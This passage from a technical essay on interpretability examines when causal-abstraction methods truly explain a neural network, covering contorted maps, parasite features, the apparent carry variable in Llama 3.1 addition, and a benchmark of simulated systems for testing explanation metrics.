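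Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if only a very contorted map connects the two, because someone can still use the map to control the network. An experimenter who sets B₁ through the map always gets the answer that the three-gate model predicts, and can change B₁ without disturbing B₂. Such a map would give a complete explanation if explaining a system only meant answering what-if questions about it and being able to control it.

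But they argue that some true claims of implementation explain little. People have seen a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training, on a task that nobody has defined completely. They almost never want to explain just one fixed list of inputs and outputs. An algorithm helps them predict the system's behaviour only if the system encodes it in a form "native to how the system works".

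Their circuit that stores D₁ (whether the items in the first pair are the same) and D₂ (the final answer) is a good test of this reply. Recoding D₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" turns the circuit into the three-gate model.

In the original circuit, D₁ has no effect on the output because nothing uses it. Suppose pair one differs and pair two is the same, so that D₁ and D₂ are both 0 and the answer is "no match". Setting D₁ to 1 while leaving D₂ alone changes nothing in the output. In the recoded version, the two coordinates are 0 and 1. Setting the first to 1 gives 1 and 1, which translates back into D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, so the answer becomes "match", as the three-gate model predicts. The swap worked because translating back overwrote the stored answer, as it does in the proof.

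Most people would deny that this circuit runs the three-gate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation. They imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces and now sees arrows pointing up or down. If the child uses the three-gate algorithm, she only has to treat the arrows as new values of the third and fourth inputs.

This example does not distinguish the two circuits, though. The recoded circuit receives the same four inputs and computes the same answer, so it would handle the arrows equally well. Any two algorithms that give the same output for every input can lead to different predictions only about mistakes, interventions or learning.

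Further learning does distinguish the three-gate algorithm from the recoded circuit. Suppose the child can't yet tell the arrows apart and practises only on examples where the objects in pair one are the same. With the three-gate algorithm, she has to learn one new comparison, which will then work whatever the first pair is. The recoded circuit has no separate place for that comparison, so it could learn the right answers for the practice examples and still fail when the objects in pair one differ. The reply is therefore right about further learning, and this is a reason to care which algorithm a system uses even when the answers are the same.

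Even with this reply, if the map is unrestricted, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds nothing to the five assumptions. The explanation then depends entirely on the requirement that the encoding be native to the system, and causal abstraction does not define what that means. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that implementation is not enough and that the right restrictions on maps may vary between systems and tasks. They expect progress to come from studying how systems learn.

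They also find it somewhat reassuring that the contorted maps were hard to find in practice, reporting that even a reversible network with several layers could not learn them. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. For the three-gate model, the reversible network learned a map easily, even on untrained networks. The Pythia experiment with new names supports the reply much better, because a match without understanding failed to carry over to the new names, while a match with a competent model succeeded.

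### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the maps would not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched a network small enough to check its parts exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They worked with groups of ordinary neurons, without rotations or any other recoding.

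The researchers first chose an algorithm and then looked for places in the network that matched it. At least 56 formulas built from AND, OR and NOT compute XOR. They tested only two of these and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network. They found 85 circuits, meaning sub-networks that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. This added more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

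The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 with the first method and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions.

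These counts somewhat overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both are true if the network does the same calculation in both places. The perfect alignments for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because each implies a different set of intermediate steps and IIA gives no reason to prefer one.

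The researchers found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Having several explanations that work may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but finding out which steps the network takes requires more evidence than IIA provides.

### Penalties, controls and conditions on the map

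The obvious way to discourage contorted maps is to penalise complexity. The map in the proof needs an entry for every mixture of inputs, so doubling the number of inputs from 16 to 32 increases the number of entries from 4,080 to 32,736. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles, however many inputs there are. A penalty on description length would therefore quickly rule out the proof's map. It would be less effective against a reversible network, which can be fairly compact and still perform much of the algorithm's computation.

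Researchers have already had this debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute the property itself instead of finding it there. Proposed remedies included limiting a probe's capacity to memorise, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, and measuring how briefly it can be described. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody settled the debate. Reporting IIA for a series of increasingly complex maps still seems better than choosing one map in advance, because the Pythia results show that the simplest successful map changes as a model learns.

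Another approach is to run the same search on networks where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The title refers to a demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, without correcting for the number of comparisons, found apparent brain activity. In the test, a researcher applies the method to many randomised versions of a network and checks whether the explanation of the real network fits better than those of the randomised ones. The eight-layer map on the Pythia models would fail because it fits untrained models almost perfectly, but the rotation would pass.

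Every study of this kind should include a control with random networks, but it only excludes matches that random networks also produce, so a wrong algorithm could still pass. In the experiment with the two-AND and one-AND algorithms, untrained networks often exceeded 80% with non-linear maps, while trained networks reached nearly 100% for the algorithm they had not learned.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study which changes of coordinates are harmless when a representation's coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it transforms each block separately and then at most reorders the coordinates. The transformation within each block must be invertible but can be arbitrarily non-linear.

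Their example of a harmful change resembles the recoded circuit. Two bits are stored separately, and the change replaces the first with the XOR of the two and keeps the second. An intervention that set the first bit to 0 in the old coordinates now copies the second coordinate into the first, so it no longer sets anything to a fixed value. By this standard, the recoded circuit is a problem because its map mixes D₁ with D₂, whether or not the map is linear.

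However, the theorem assumes the blocks are already known, and finding them is the hard part. If the blocks are single neurons, most rotations also mix them and are therefore excluded, including the 20-degree rotation that revealed the stored inputs in the two-neuron network. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) relies partly on a similar restriction, requiring separate groups of the original variables, and acknowledges that its measure can't exclude contrived maps by itself. It also changes several variables at once to catch interactions that single changes miss. This is a sensible precaution, but the map in the proof would still pass because it already accounts for every combination of swaps.

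Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether they can distinguish one network's variants from the other's using linear comparisons of the activations. Their score is near 1 if the two sets of variants can't be distinguished this way, and near 0 if they can.

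They tested the method on transformers that they had programmed with six known algorithms for checking whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average with one another, but 0.01 with the two based on counting. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method can therefore detect a difference between algorithms before anyone has described either of them. But it compares activations linearly, so two networks that encode the same algorithm in different non-linear ways could appear to use different algorithms.

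## The carried digit in addition: a match that the model does not use

Unrestricted maps can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task. Restricting the search to linear maps removes most, but not all, of that freedom. In a language model that adds two-digit numbers, a search found a "carry" variable using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The variable controls the answer, although the model probably doesn't use it.

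At school, people learn to add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1, carrying 1, and then adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 91. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that language models do the same. Their high-level model of addition has a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, and adds this carry to the two tens digits.

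An interchange intervention can test this. Let the base be 27 + 64, where the carry is 1, and the source 18 + 11, where it is 0. Copying the carry from the source into the base changes the high-level model's answer from 91 to 81. If the language model has a carry variable, copying the matching part of its activations should also produce 81.

Rotations mostly failed to find such a part. The best IIA from DAS was 65% in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 35%, no better than chance, in the smaller Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggested that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form such as the onion representations of small recurrent networks. They hoped more complex maps would do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better at locating causal variables in a later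 competition on the same benchmark.

### How a map can join two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, explains how a score can improve without progress. Its opening thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that uses English verbs correctly, with "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". The new neuron is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

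Under a nonsense rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model doesn't follow this rule, but the right map can make it look as if gender controlled the verb.

To see why, let x be the value of the new neuron and y the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. The verb is singular if y is below 0 and plural if y is above 0. The base is "the man", at (−1, −1), and the source is "the woman", at (1, −1). Both subjects are singular, so the two points differ only in x.

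A rotation picks out a direction at some angle θ to the x-axis. Swapping along that direction raises the base's y by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is at most 1. The best angle, 45 degrees, moves the base to (0, 0), which is on the boundary, so no rotation can make the verb plural.

A linear map that also stretches the plane can cross the boundary. One example is p = x and q = y − x. The base has p = −1 and q = 0, and the source has p = 1. Copying p from the source into the base gives p = 1 and q = 0, which means x = 1 and y = 1, so the verb becomes plural.

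| What the experimenter copies from "the woman" | Where "the man" ends up | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | singular |
| The position along the 45-degree direction | (0, 0) | on the boundary |
| The coordinate p | (1, 1) | plural |
| Both coordinates | (1, −1) | singular |

The last row shows that the plural verb can't come from anything in the source, because copying everything the source has in this plane leaves the verb singular. The map produces the plural verb by turning a difference in x between the base and the source into a change in y, even though the two have the same y.

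Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, in which the alignment map combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output.

Rotations are safe in this example only because of the scale of the new neuron. If its values were −3 and +3, the model would behave the same, since no other part of the model uses the neuron. But a swap along the 45-degree direction would move the base from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would become plural.

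### The conditions of the theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a match under three conditions:

1. Some direction steers the output. Far enough along it one way, the model always gives one answer, and far enough the other way, it always gives the other.
2. Some direction separates the inputs into two groups with a gap between them.
3. The groups are compact enough compared with the gap.

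The third condition is about how strongly the map converts a difference along the separating direction into movement along the steering direction. Call this factor the gain. It has to be large enough that a swap between the groups always crosses the boundary:

gain × gap between the groups > the longest distance any input has to travel to cross.

It also has to be small enough that a swap within a group never crosses it:

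gain × spread within a group < the distance from the boundary to the nearest input.

The third condition guarantees that some gain satisfies both inequalities. In the example, the gap is 2 and the distance is 1, so the gain must be more than 1/2. A rotation's gain is at most 1/2 when the two directions are perpendicular, while a map that stretches can have any gain. A second theorem shows that rotations can also produce parasite features if the gap between the groups is large enough relative to the range of the steering direction.

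Neither theorem requires the two directions to be related. However, like the theorem about unrestricted maps, both require the model to give the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes, a condition the paper doesn't list. Llama meets this condition for addition, but a normal English model doesn't meet it for the nonsense rule, so for that rule the theorem explains only the swaps between a masculine and a feminine subject.

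### The nonsense rule in real language models

Real models often encode a subject's gender already, so they don't need an extra neuron. Sutter and colleagues tested the nonsense rule on the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B, using sentences such as "The woman next to the counter". Their map rotates the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs.

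Swapping one of the two coordinates strongly affected the verb in many layers, generally more than swapping along a learned rotation did. The same was true of Qwen2-1.5B, where swapping a coordinate in the best layer raised the odds of the verb that fits the nonsense rule about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold. The researchers leave open whether rotations found parasite features in that model, but something made the verb depend on gender, which is not a rule of English.

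They also made Llama 3.1 8B's judgement of a review depend on the review's subject. The model read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to say whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The map linked entertainment to "positive" and food to "negative". Copying one coordinate from a sentence about the other topic multiplied the odds of that topic's label, relative to the other label, by 37. New names had exposed the spurious match with an untrained Pythia model, but this match persisted in test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training. It was imperfect, though, because swaps between two sentences on the same topic still shifted the label when they should have changed nothing.

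These examples are harmless in themselves, because nobody would propose either rule as an explanation of a language model. But a reasonable person might believe that a model uses the carried digit when it adds.

### The carry in Llama 3.1

The researchers trained the same kind of map for the carry on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The map succeeded much more often than a rotation and worked best in layer 20.

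To examine the map, the researchers moved sums to points across the plane of its two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 were on either side of the groups. Moving a sum from one group's position to the other's therefore has no effect, as the last row of the table shows. The answer changes only when the swap creates a combination of coordinates that ordinary sums don't have.

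The result was different for a real rule of grammar, subject-verb agreement ("the key is", "the keys are"). The researchers trained a map on this rule in Pythia 1B. At the best layer, the map raised the odds of the intended verb about 74-fold. Singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the plural region. The same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

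Sutter and colleagues also treat the right angle between the separating and steering directions as a sign of a parasite feature. This is weaker evidence, because a map that stretches the plane changes its angles, though not which region an input lies in. Directions that look perpendicular in the learned coordinates may therefore not be perpendicular in the model.

The most convincing evidence against the carry came from new maps that the researchers trained to turn the difference between carrying and not carrying into a change of 1, 2, 3 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. With 7, switching off the carry should turn 91 into 84. No sensible method of addition works like this, but the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Passing the same test for 10 is therefore hardly evidence of a carry. The benchmark accepts any invertible map and scores it by IIA, so it would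 probably have counted the parasite feature as an improvement on rotations.

None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable. The model could still store one in a non-linear form, or somewhere the map didn't cover.

### Removing what the map found

A removal test shows whether the model needs the part that an experimenter has learned to control. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that could no longer carry would get almost half of all sums wrong. When Sutter and colleagues set the two coordinates in layer 20 to zero, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. The two coordinates may matter slightly more than random ones, but the difference is about three sums in a thousand.

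The researchers acknowledge that later layers in a language model sometimes take over the work of a missing part. A small drop in performance when a part is removed is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use it. A second copy of the variable elsewhere in the layer would also keep the drop small.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show the effect of removing an essential part of the same model. Their paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition.

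| What the researchers removed from Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The two coordinates found for the carry | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions of the same layer | 99.1% | 99.12% on average |
| The 28 addition neurons | 95% | 24% |
| All the other neurons in layer 18 | 95% | 86% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different prompts and 28 neurons are more than two dimensions. But Llama clearly can't compensate for every loss, so compensation is a less likely explanation for the carry result.

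### How the model may add instead

A rival description of addition needs no carry. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line. The paper calls the combined shape a helix. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10, while each number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the circle with period 100. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as when a clock hand moves forward.

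For 27 + 64, the circle with period 10 gives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 turns. This ends at the same place as 0.1 of a turn, so the last digit is 1. The circle with period 100 gives 0.27 + 0.64 = 0.91 of a turn, which is the position of 91, so the tens digit is correct without carrying a 1.

Neighbouring numbers are close together on the large circle, so a small error there can produce the wrong answer. The small circles make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed just two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, Llama became more likely to choose a neighbouring number.

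Most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence comes from GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Removing the dimensions of the helix from its representation of a number hurt addition about as much as removing the whole representation. GPT-J also makes many mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 46% are 10 too low and 28% are 10 too high. The answers that are 10 too low don't come mostly from sums that require a carry, as we would expect if the model had trouble with carrying. The researchers think the error arises when the model converts the position on the helix into an answer, because many of its neurons favour all numbers with the right last digit.

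Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation is incomplete, because they couldn't isolate the step in which GPT-J adds the angles. They also found that the helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 less well than the other two models, and they suspect that Llama partly uses other methods.

Feucht and colleagues fill some of the gap for Llama. They found that, for questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this with circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, although months repeat every 12. They located the inputs and the sum with DAS, which the rotations for the carry also rely on. Before layer 18, they could swap either input separately. After that layer, they could swap the sum but no longer cleanly swap the inputs. The 28 neurons form one group per period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

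Their account has more evidence behind it than a high IIA. Copying the activations for "6 + 8" into a question about months made the model answer "February", although DAS had learned the two tasks separately. Removing the neurons also destroyed the model's ability to add. But the researchers had to exaggerate positions on the circles tenfold to steer the answer, which suggests that the circles are only part of what later layers use.

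If this account is right, layer 20 is a strange place for the carry map to work best. Llama has already combined the two numbers by then, so a carry would serve little purpose.

Other studies describe something closer to the school method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that several language models, including the earlier Llama 3 8B, process each digit position along its own pathway. Such a model needs some way to pass information from the ones to the tens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that, when language models add several numbers, their activations for the same answer digit split further according to the incoming carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) similarly finds that arithmetic quantities become readable in a regular order as Llama 3 processes a sum. Information about the carry can therefore be present in a language model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it,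 because a parasite feature also relies on a direction that separates sums by their carry.

The circles and the separate pathways may describe different models, or different parts of the same calculation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the causal evidence is currently stronger for the circles.

### Interpretability illusions and the reply

In an earlier debate about a similar problem, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) warned of an "interpretability illusion". In this illusion, swapping activations along a direction changes the output as if a feature had changed, but the direction combines two others. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but normally stays the same for all the inputs. The swap changes the output by activating this second, dormant pathway.

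The thought experiment with the extra neuron is close to this case, but a parasite feature is more general, because the separating direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model and the steering direction may be active for other inputs. In the Pythia experiment, for instance, the model does use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose the verb.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had observed to how that team trained and evaluated its interventions.

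Suppose a network stores the same value in two neurons, but later layers use only one of them. The natural direction for that value runs through both neurons, so one of its two components has no effect on the output. Swapping along this direction is still a fair test, because it gives each neuron the value it would have had on the source input. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that a swap is not flawed merely because it involves a direction the model does not use.

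Makelov and colleagues are right that a correct change in the output isn't enough to show that a direction is faithful. They asked for more evidence, and never concluded that swapping along a direction is useless. The two sides are closer than a reader might think from the titles, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper.

The swap is harmful if it changes something that was the same in both runs. The swap with the two neurons doesn't, but the one with "the man" and "the woman" changes the coordinate for the verb from −1 to 1, although it was −1 for both sentences. An experimenter who has some idea which direction steers the output can check this without settling what counts as an illusion.

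In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state such assumptions, including the assumption that an intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. They report that none of the 30 papers in an audit had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. However, the people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find such a section even if one existed. A smaller audit, which covered the main text of ten papers, also found none.

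### Activations that no input produces

One safeguard is to check whether a swap leaves the model in a state it could reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared normal activations with those produced by three common kinds of intervention, including DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed more from normal activations than two samples of normal activations differ from each other. This happened even when the interventions changed the output as intended.

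Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which affects only directions that have no influence on the model's output, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways. The distinction is necessary because the distance from normal activations doesn't determine whether a change matters. A large change to a neuron has no effect if no later computation uses that neuron, while a small change across a decision boundary can reverse the answer.

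Staying close to normal activations isn't a guarantee either. In the example with two coordinates, the swap moves "the man" to (1, 1), which is unusual for a sentence about one man but exactly where the model puts "the women". A check that compares the altered activations with everything the model normally produces would not detect a problem.

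## Ten simulated systems whose correct explanation is known

Nobody knows for certain how Llama adds, so nobody can check a conclusion about its carry against the right answer. Researchers can instead test their methods on systems that people already understand.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded its activity as it started each one.

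Engineers have a good high-level description of this chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a value in one of its registers (one-byte stores) or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. Its arithmetic unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to this description, and the methods did not.

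One experiment removed a single transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only some of them. The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so none is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong, though someone who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that some of its parts were.

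The other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another, correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (the register for results of arithmetic). For Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

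Intervening is not enough by itself. The experiment removed transistors but had no high-level model that predicted what each removal would do. An experimenter who hypothesized that certain transistors store one bit of a number could have set that bit and checked the next sum. Jonas and Kording say that a hypothesis with the right structure would be fairly easy to test, and that the removals might have been more informative with a simpler task than a game, such as one repeated calculation. They recommend testing methods on processors before trusting them on brains.

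### The benchmark

The 6502 is one of ten systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, a July 2026 benchmark whose creators include Méloux and Portet. They had earlier counted the thousands of explanations for a six-neuron XOR network. For each system, the benchmark supplies a detailed simulation, an accepted high-level model, a handwritten abstraction map, and one or more deliberately broken variants. A good measure of explanations should give almost no error for the accepted model and a clear error for the broken variants.

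| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One broken variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 moving particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for two populations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat never spreads |
| Heat on a plate | Vibrating grid of atoms | Heat equation | Heat spreads 10 times too fast |
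| Magnet | Simulated atoms with spins | Fixed grid of spins | Neighbours interact twice as strongly |
| Compiled transformer | Network activations | Program that ranks three numbers | Ranks in reverse order |
| Fly embryo genes | Gene levels in six cells | A signal switches on a gene next door | Map uses the wrong cells |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Addition of two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
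| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Two logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| 6502 chip | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The transformer's weights come from Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into a neural network that carries it out. The program is therefore the transformer's correct explanation.

The gas shows how the two levels are compared. Its 128 particles attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. The high-level model has three variables, pressure P, volume V and temperature T, and one rule, P = NT/V, where N is the number of particles. Suppose an experimenter sets the volume to 2,560 and the temperature to 3.42, in the simulation's own units. The high-level model gives a pressure of 128 × 3.42 / 2,560, or about 0.171. For the low-level model, the simulator puts the particles in a box of that volume, holds them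 at that temperature, lets them move, and calculates the pressure from their motion and the forces between them. The difference between the two pressures is the error for this intervention.

In a thin gas like this one, the average error was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose steadily as the researchers packed the particles more tightly, and approached 1 at about nine times the original density. In a cold gas the particles clumped together and the error was about 0.8. When the researchers tried different powers of T in the rule, the error was lowest at the correct power, 1. The measure therefore shows how well the gas law explains these particles and under which conditions it explains them well.

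The researchers also tested the van der Waals equation, which corrects the gas law for the size and attraction of the particles. They describe it as slightly more faithful in most conditions. In the thin gas, however, its error was lower than the gas law's when the models predicted pressure but higher when they predicted volume or temperature. Each figure is based on ten samples, so these small differences may be noise. The equation's advantage was clearer at moderate densities, where its corrections matter.

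### Why matching outputs is not enough

The researchers compared more than thirty measures from four families:

- Observational measures compare the outputs of the two models on ordinary inputs, for example by their mean squared error.
- Functional measures compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change.
- Information-theoretic measures include tests of whether a simple classifier can read the high-level variables from the system's internal state.
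- Causal measures compare the two models under interventions on their variables. IIA belongs here.

One of the benchmark's small test cases shows why the first three families have trouble. A system doubles its input and adds 3, so m = 2x and z = m + 3. A false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so their outputs match on every input and change identically when the input changes. Decoding doesn't distinguish them either, because anyone who can decode 2x from the system can multiply it by 1.5 to get 3x. But if an experimenter sets m to 6, the system returns 9 and the false explanation returns 7.

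*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them does not tell them apart, but holding a magnet near them does.

A measure passed on a system if it scored the accepted explanation at most 0.10 and a broken one at least 0.15. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave large errors even for accepted explanations. Others were usually right when they classified an explanation as broken but missed many broken ones. The measures based on causal abstraction best distinguished accepted explanations from broken ones, and they applied to every kind of system, whereas some of the others work only for processes over time. The ranking of individual measures is less reliable than the difference between families, because the researchers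 acknowledge that they gave at least one functional measure too few samples on several systems.

### Causal abstraction error

The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), estimates how badly the consistency condition fails on average. It works as follows:

1. Pick some high-level variables at random and a random value for each.
2. Pick, also at random, a low-level state that translates into those values.
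3. Set both models accordingly and run them.
4. Translate the low-level result and measure how far it is from the high-level one.
5. Repeat, and average the distances.

A second version starts from a random low-level change and translates it upwards, which matters when a high-level variable is an ambiguous aggregate. If the variable were total cholesterol, this version would pick different mixtures of LDL and HDL for the same total, and the conflicting results would raise the error.

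IIA copies values that arose on another input and compares only the final outputs, whereas CAE can set a variable to any value in its range and can also compare intermediate variables. In the example with m = 2x, IIA misses the error. If the source input is 3, the swap sets m to 6 in the system and to 9 in the false explanation, but both return 9. CAE detects the error by comparing the values of m.

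CAE also tests the variables that an explanation leaves out. An explanation in terms of a few neurons usually implies that the rest don't matter for the behaviour in question, and most earlier versions of causal abstraction assumed this without testing it. In some rounds, CAE overwrites the omitted variables with random values. The high-level model has no counterpart for this change, so its prediction stays the same, and any change in the system's translated result counts as error.

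The error across several levels is also at most the sum of the errors between adjacent levels. If a model of the 6502's gates has an error of 0.02 relative to the transistors, and a model of its instructions has an error of 0.03 relative to the gates, then the instruction model has an error of at most 0.05 relative to the transistors. The proof requires a particular measure of distance and compatible ways of sampling interventions at each level.

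### Six broken explanations

The researchers designed six small cases in which a false explanation matches the system on ordinary inputs. They then checked which measures scored the false explanation significantly differently from a true one over 100 runs.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the test of omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It omits a resource that affects the final number of prey | misses | misses | detects |
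| 2. It omits a backup path to the output | misses | misses | detects |
| 3. A middle variable has the wrong value, and a later rule compensates | misses | detects | detects |
| 4. A middle variable with no effect appears as a cause of the output | detects | detects | detects |
| 5. A rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | detects | detects | detects |
| 6. A middle variable that causes the output appears to have no effect | misses | detects | detects |

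By its definition, IIA should detect the errors in two of the six cases, the fourth and the sixth, but in the benchmark it detected the fifth instead of the sixth. In the sixth case, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. With a base input of 0 and a source input of 1, copying m changes the system's output from 2 to 5. The explanation still gives 2, so the swap should expose the error. In the fifth case, the error concerns a value that ordinary runs don't produce, so copying values from those runs should never expose it. The discrepancy probably comes from random noise in the systems or from the way the benchmark carries out the swaps.

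The second case, the XOR leak, shows why omitted variables need a test of their own. According to the explanation, X determines M and M determines the output Y. Two other variables, a and b, supposedly do nothing. In the real system, the output is

y = m OR (a XOR b).

The part in brackets is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. On ordinary runs both are 0, so y equals m and the explanation looks perfect. An experimenter can set X and M to anything without finding a mistake. Swapping in values from other runs doesn't reveal one either, because a and b are 0 in those runs too.

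| a | b | Output if m = 0 | Output if m = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | same as m |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | same as m |
| 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | same as m |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same as m |

The leak shows only in the two bold cells. The experimenter has to change a and b independently, because switching them on together would miss the leak. If m, a and b are each set to 0 or 1 at random, one test in four exposes it.

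Real networks have backup paths too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a language model can contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so a researcher may describe one correctly and miss the rest. The paper suggests more targeted interventions as a remedy.

The test would be harder to apply to a trained network than to the XOR leak, because a variable without a high-level counterpart may still matter. In the hand-built equality network, the second hidden layer belongs to no high-level variable, but overwriting it would change the answer because it carries the comparison to the output. The benchmark lets the modeller exempt such variables from the test by labelling them "internal", so someone who labelled a and b internal would hide the leak. Setting every neuron outside the explanation to a random value would probably leave a language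 model unable to produce sentences, which would be little evidence of whether the explanation was right.

### How many interventions a test needs

For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish the accepted explanation from a broken one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. This is encouraging because each intervention on a large network takes computing time. But many of the broken variants, such as the program that reverses the ranks, are wrong nearly everywhere. The researchers could also compare each broken variant with a correct explanation of the same system, whereas someone studying a new network has only a score and must decide whether it is low enough.

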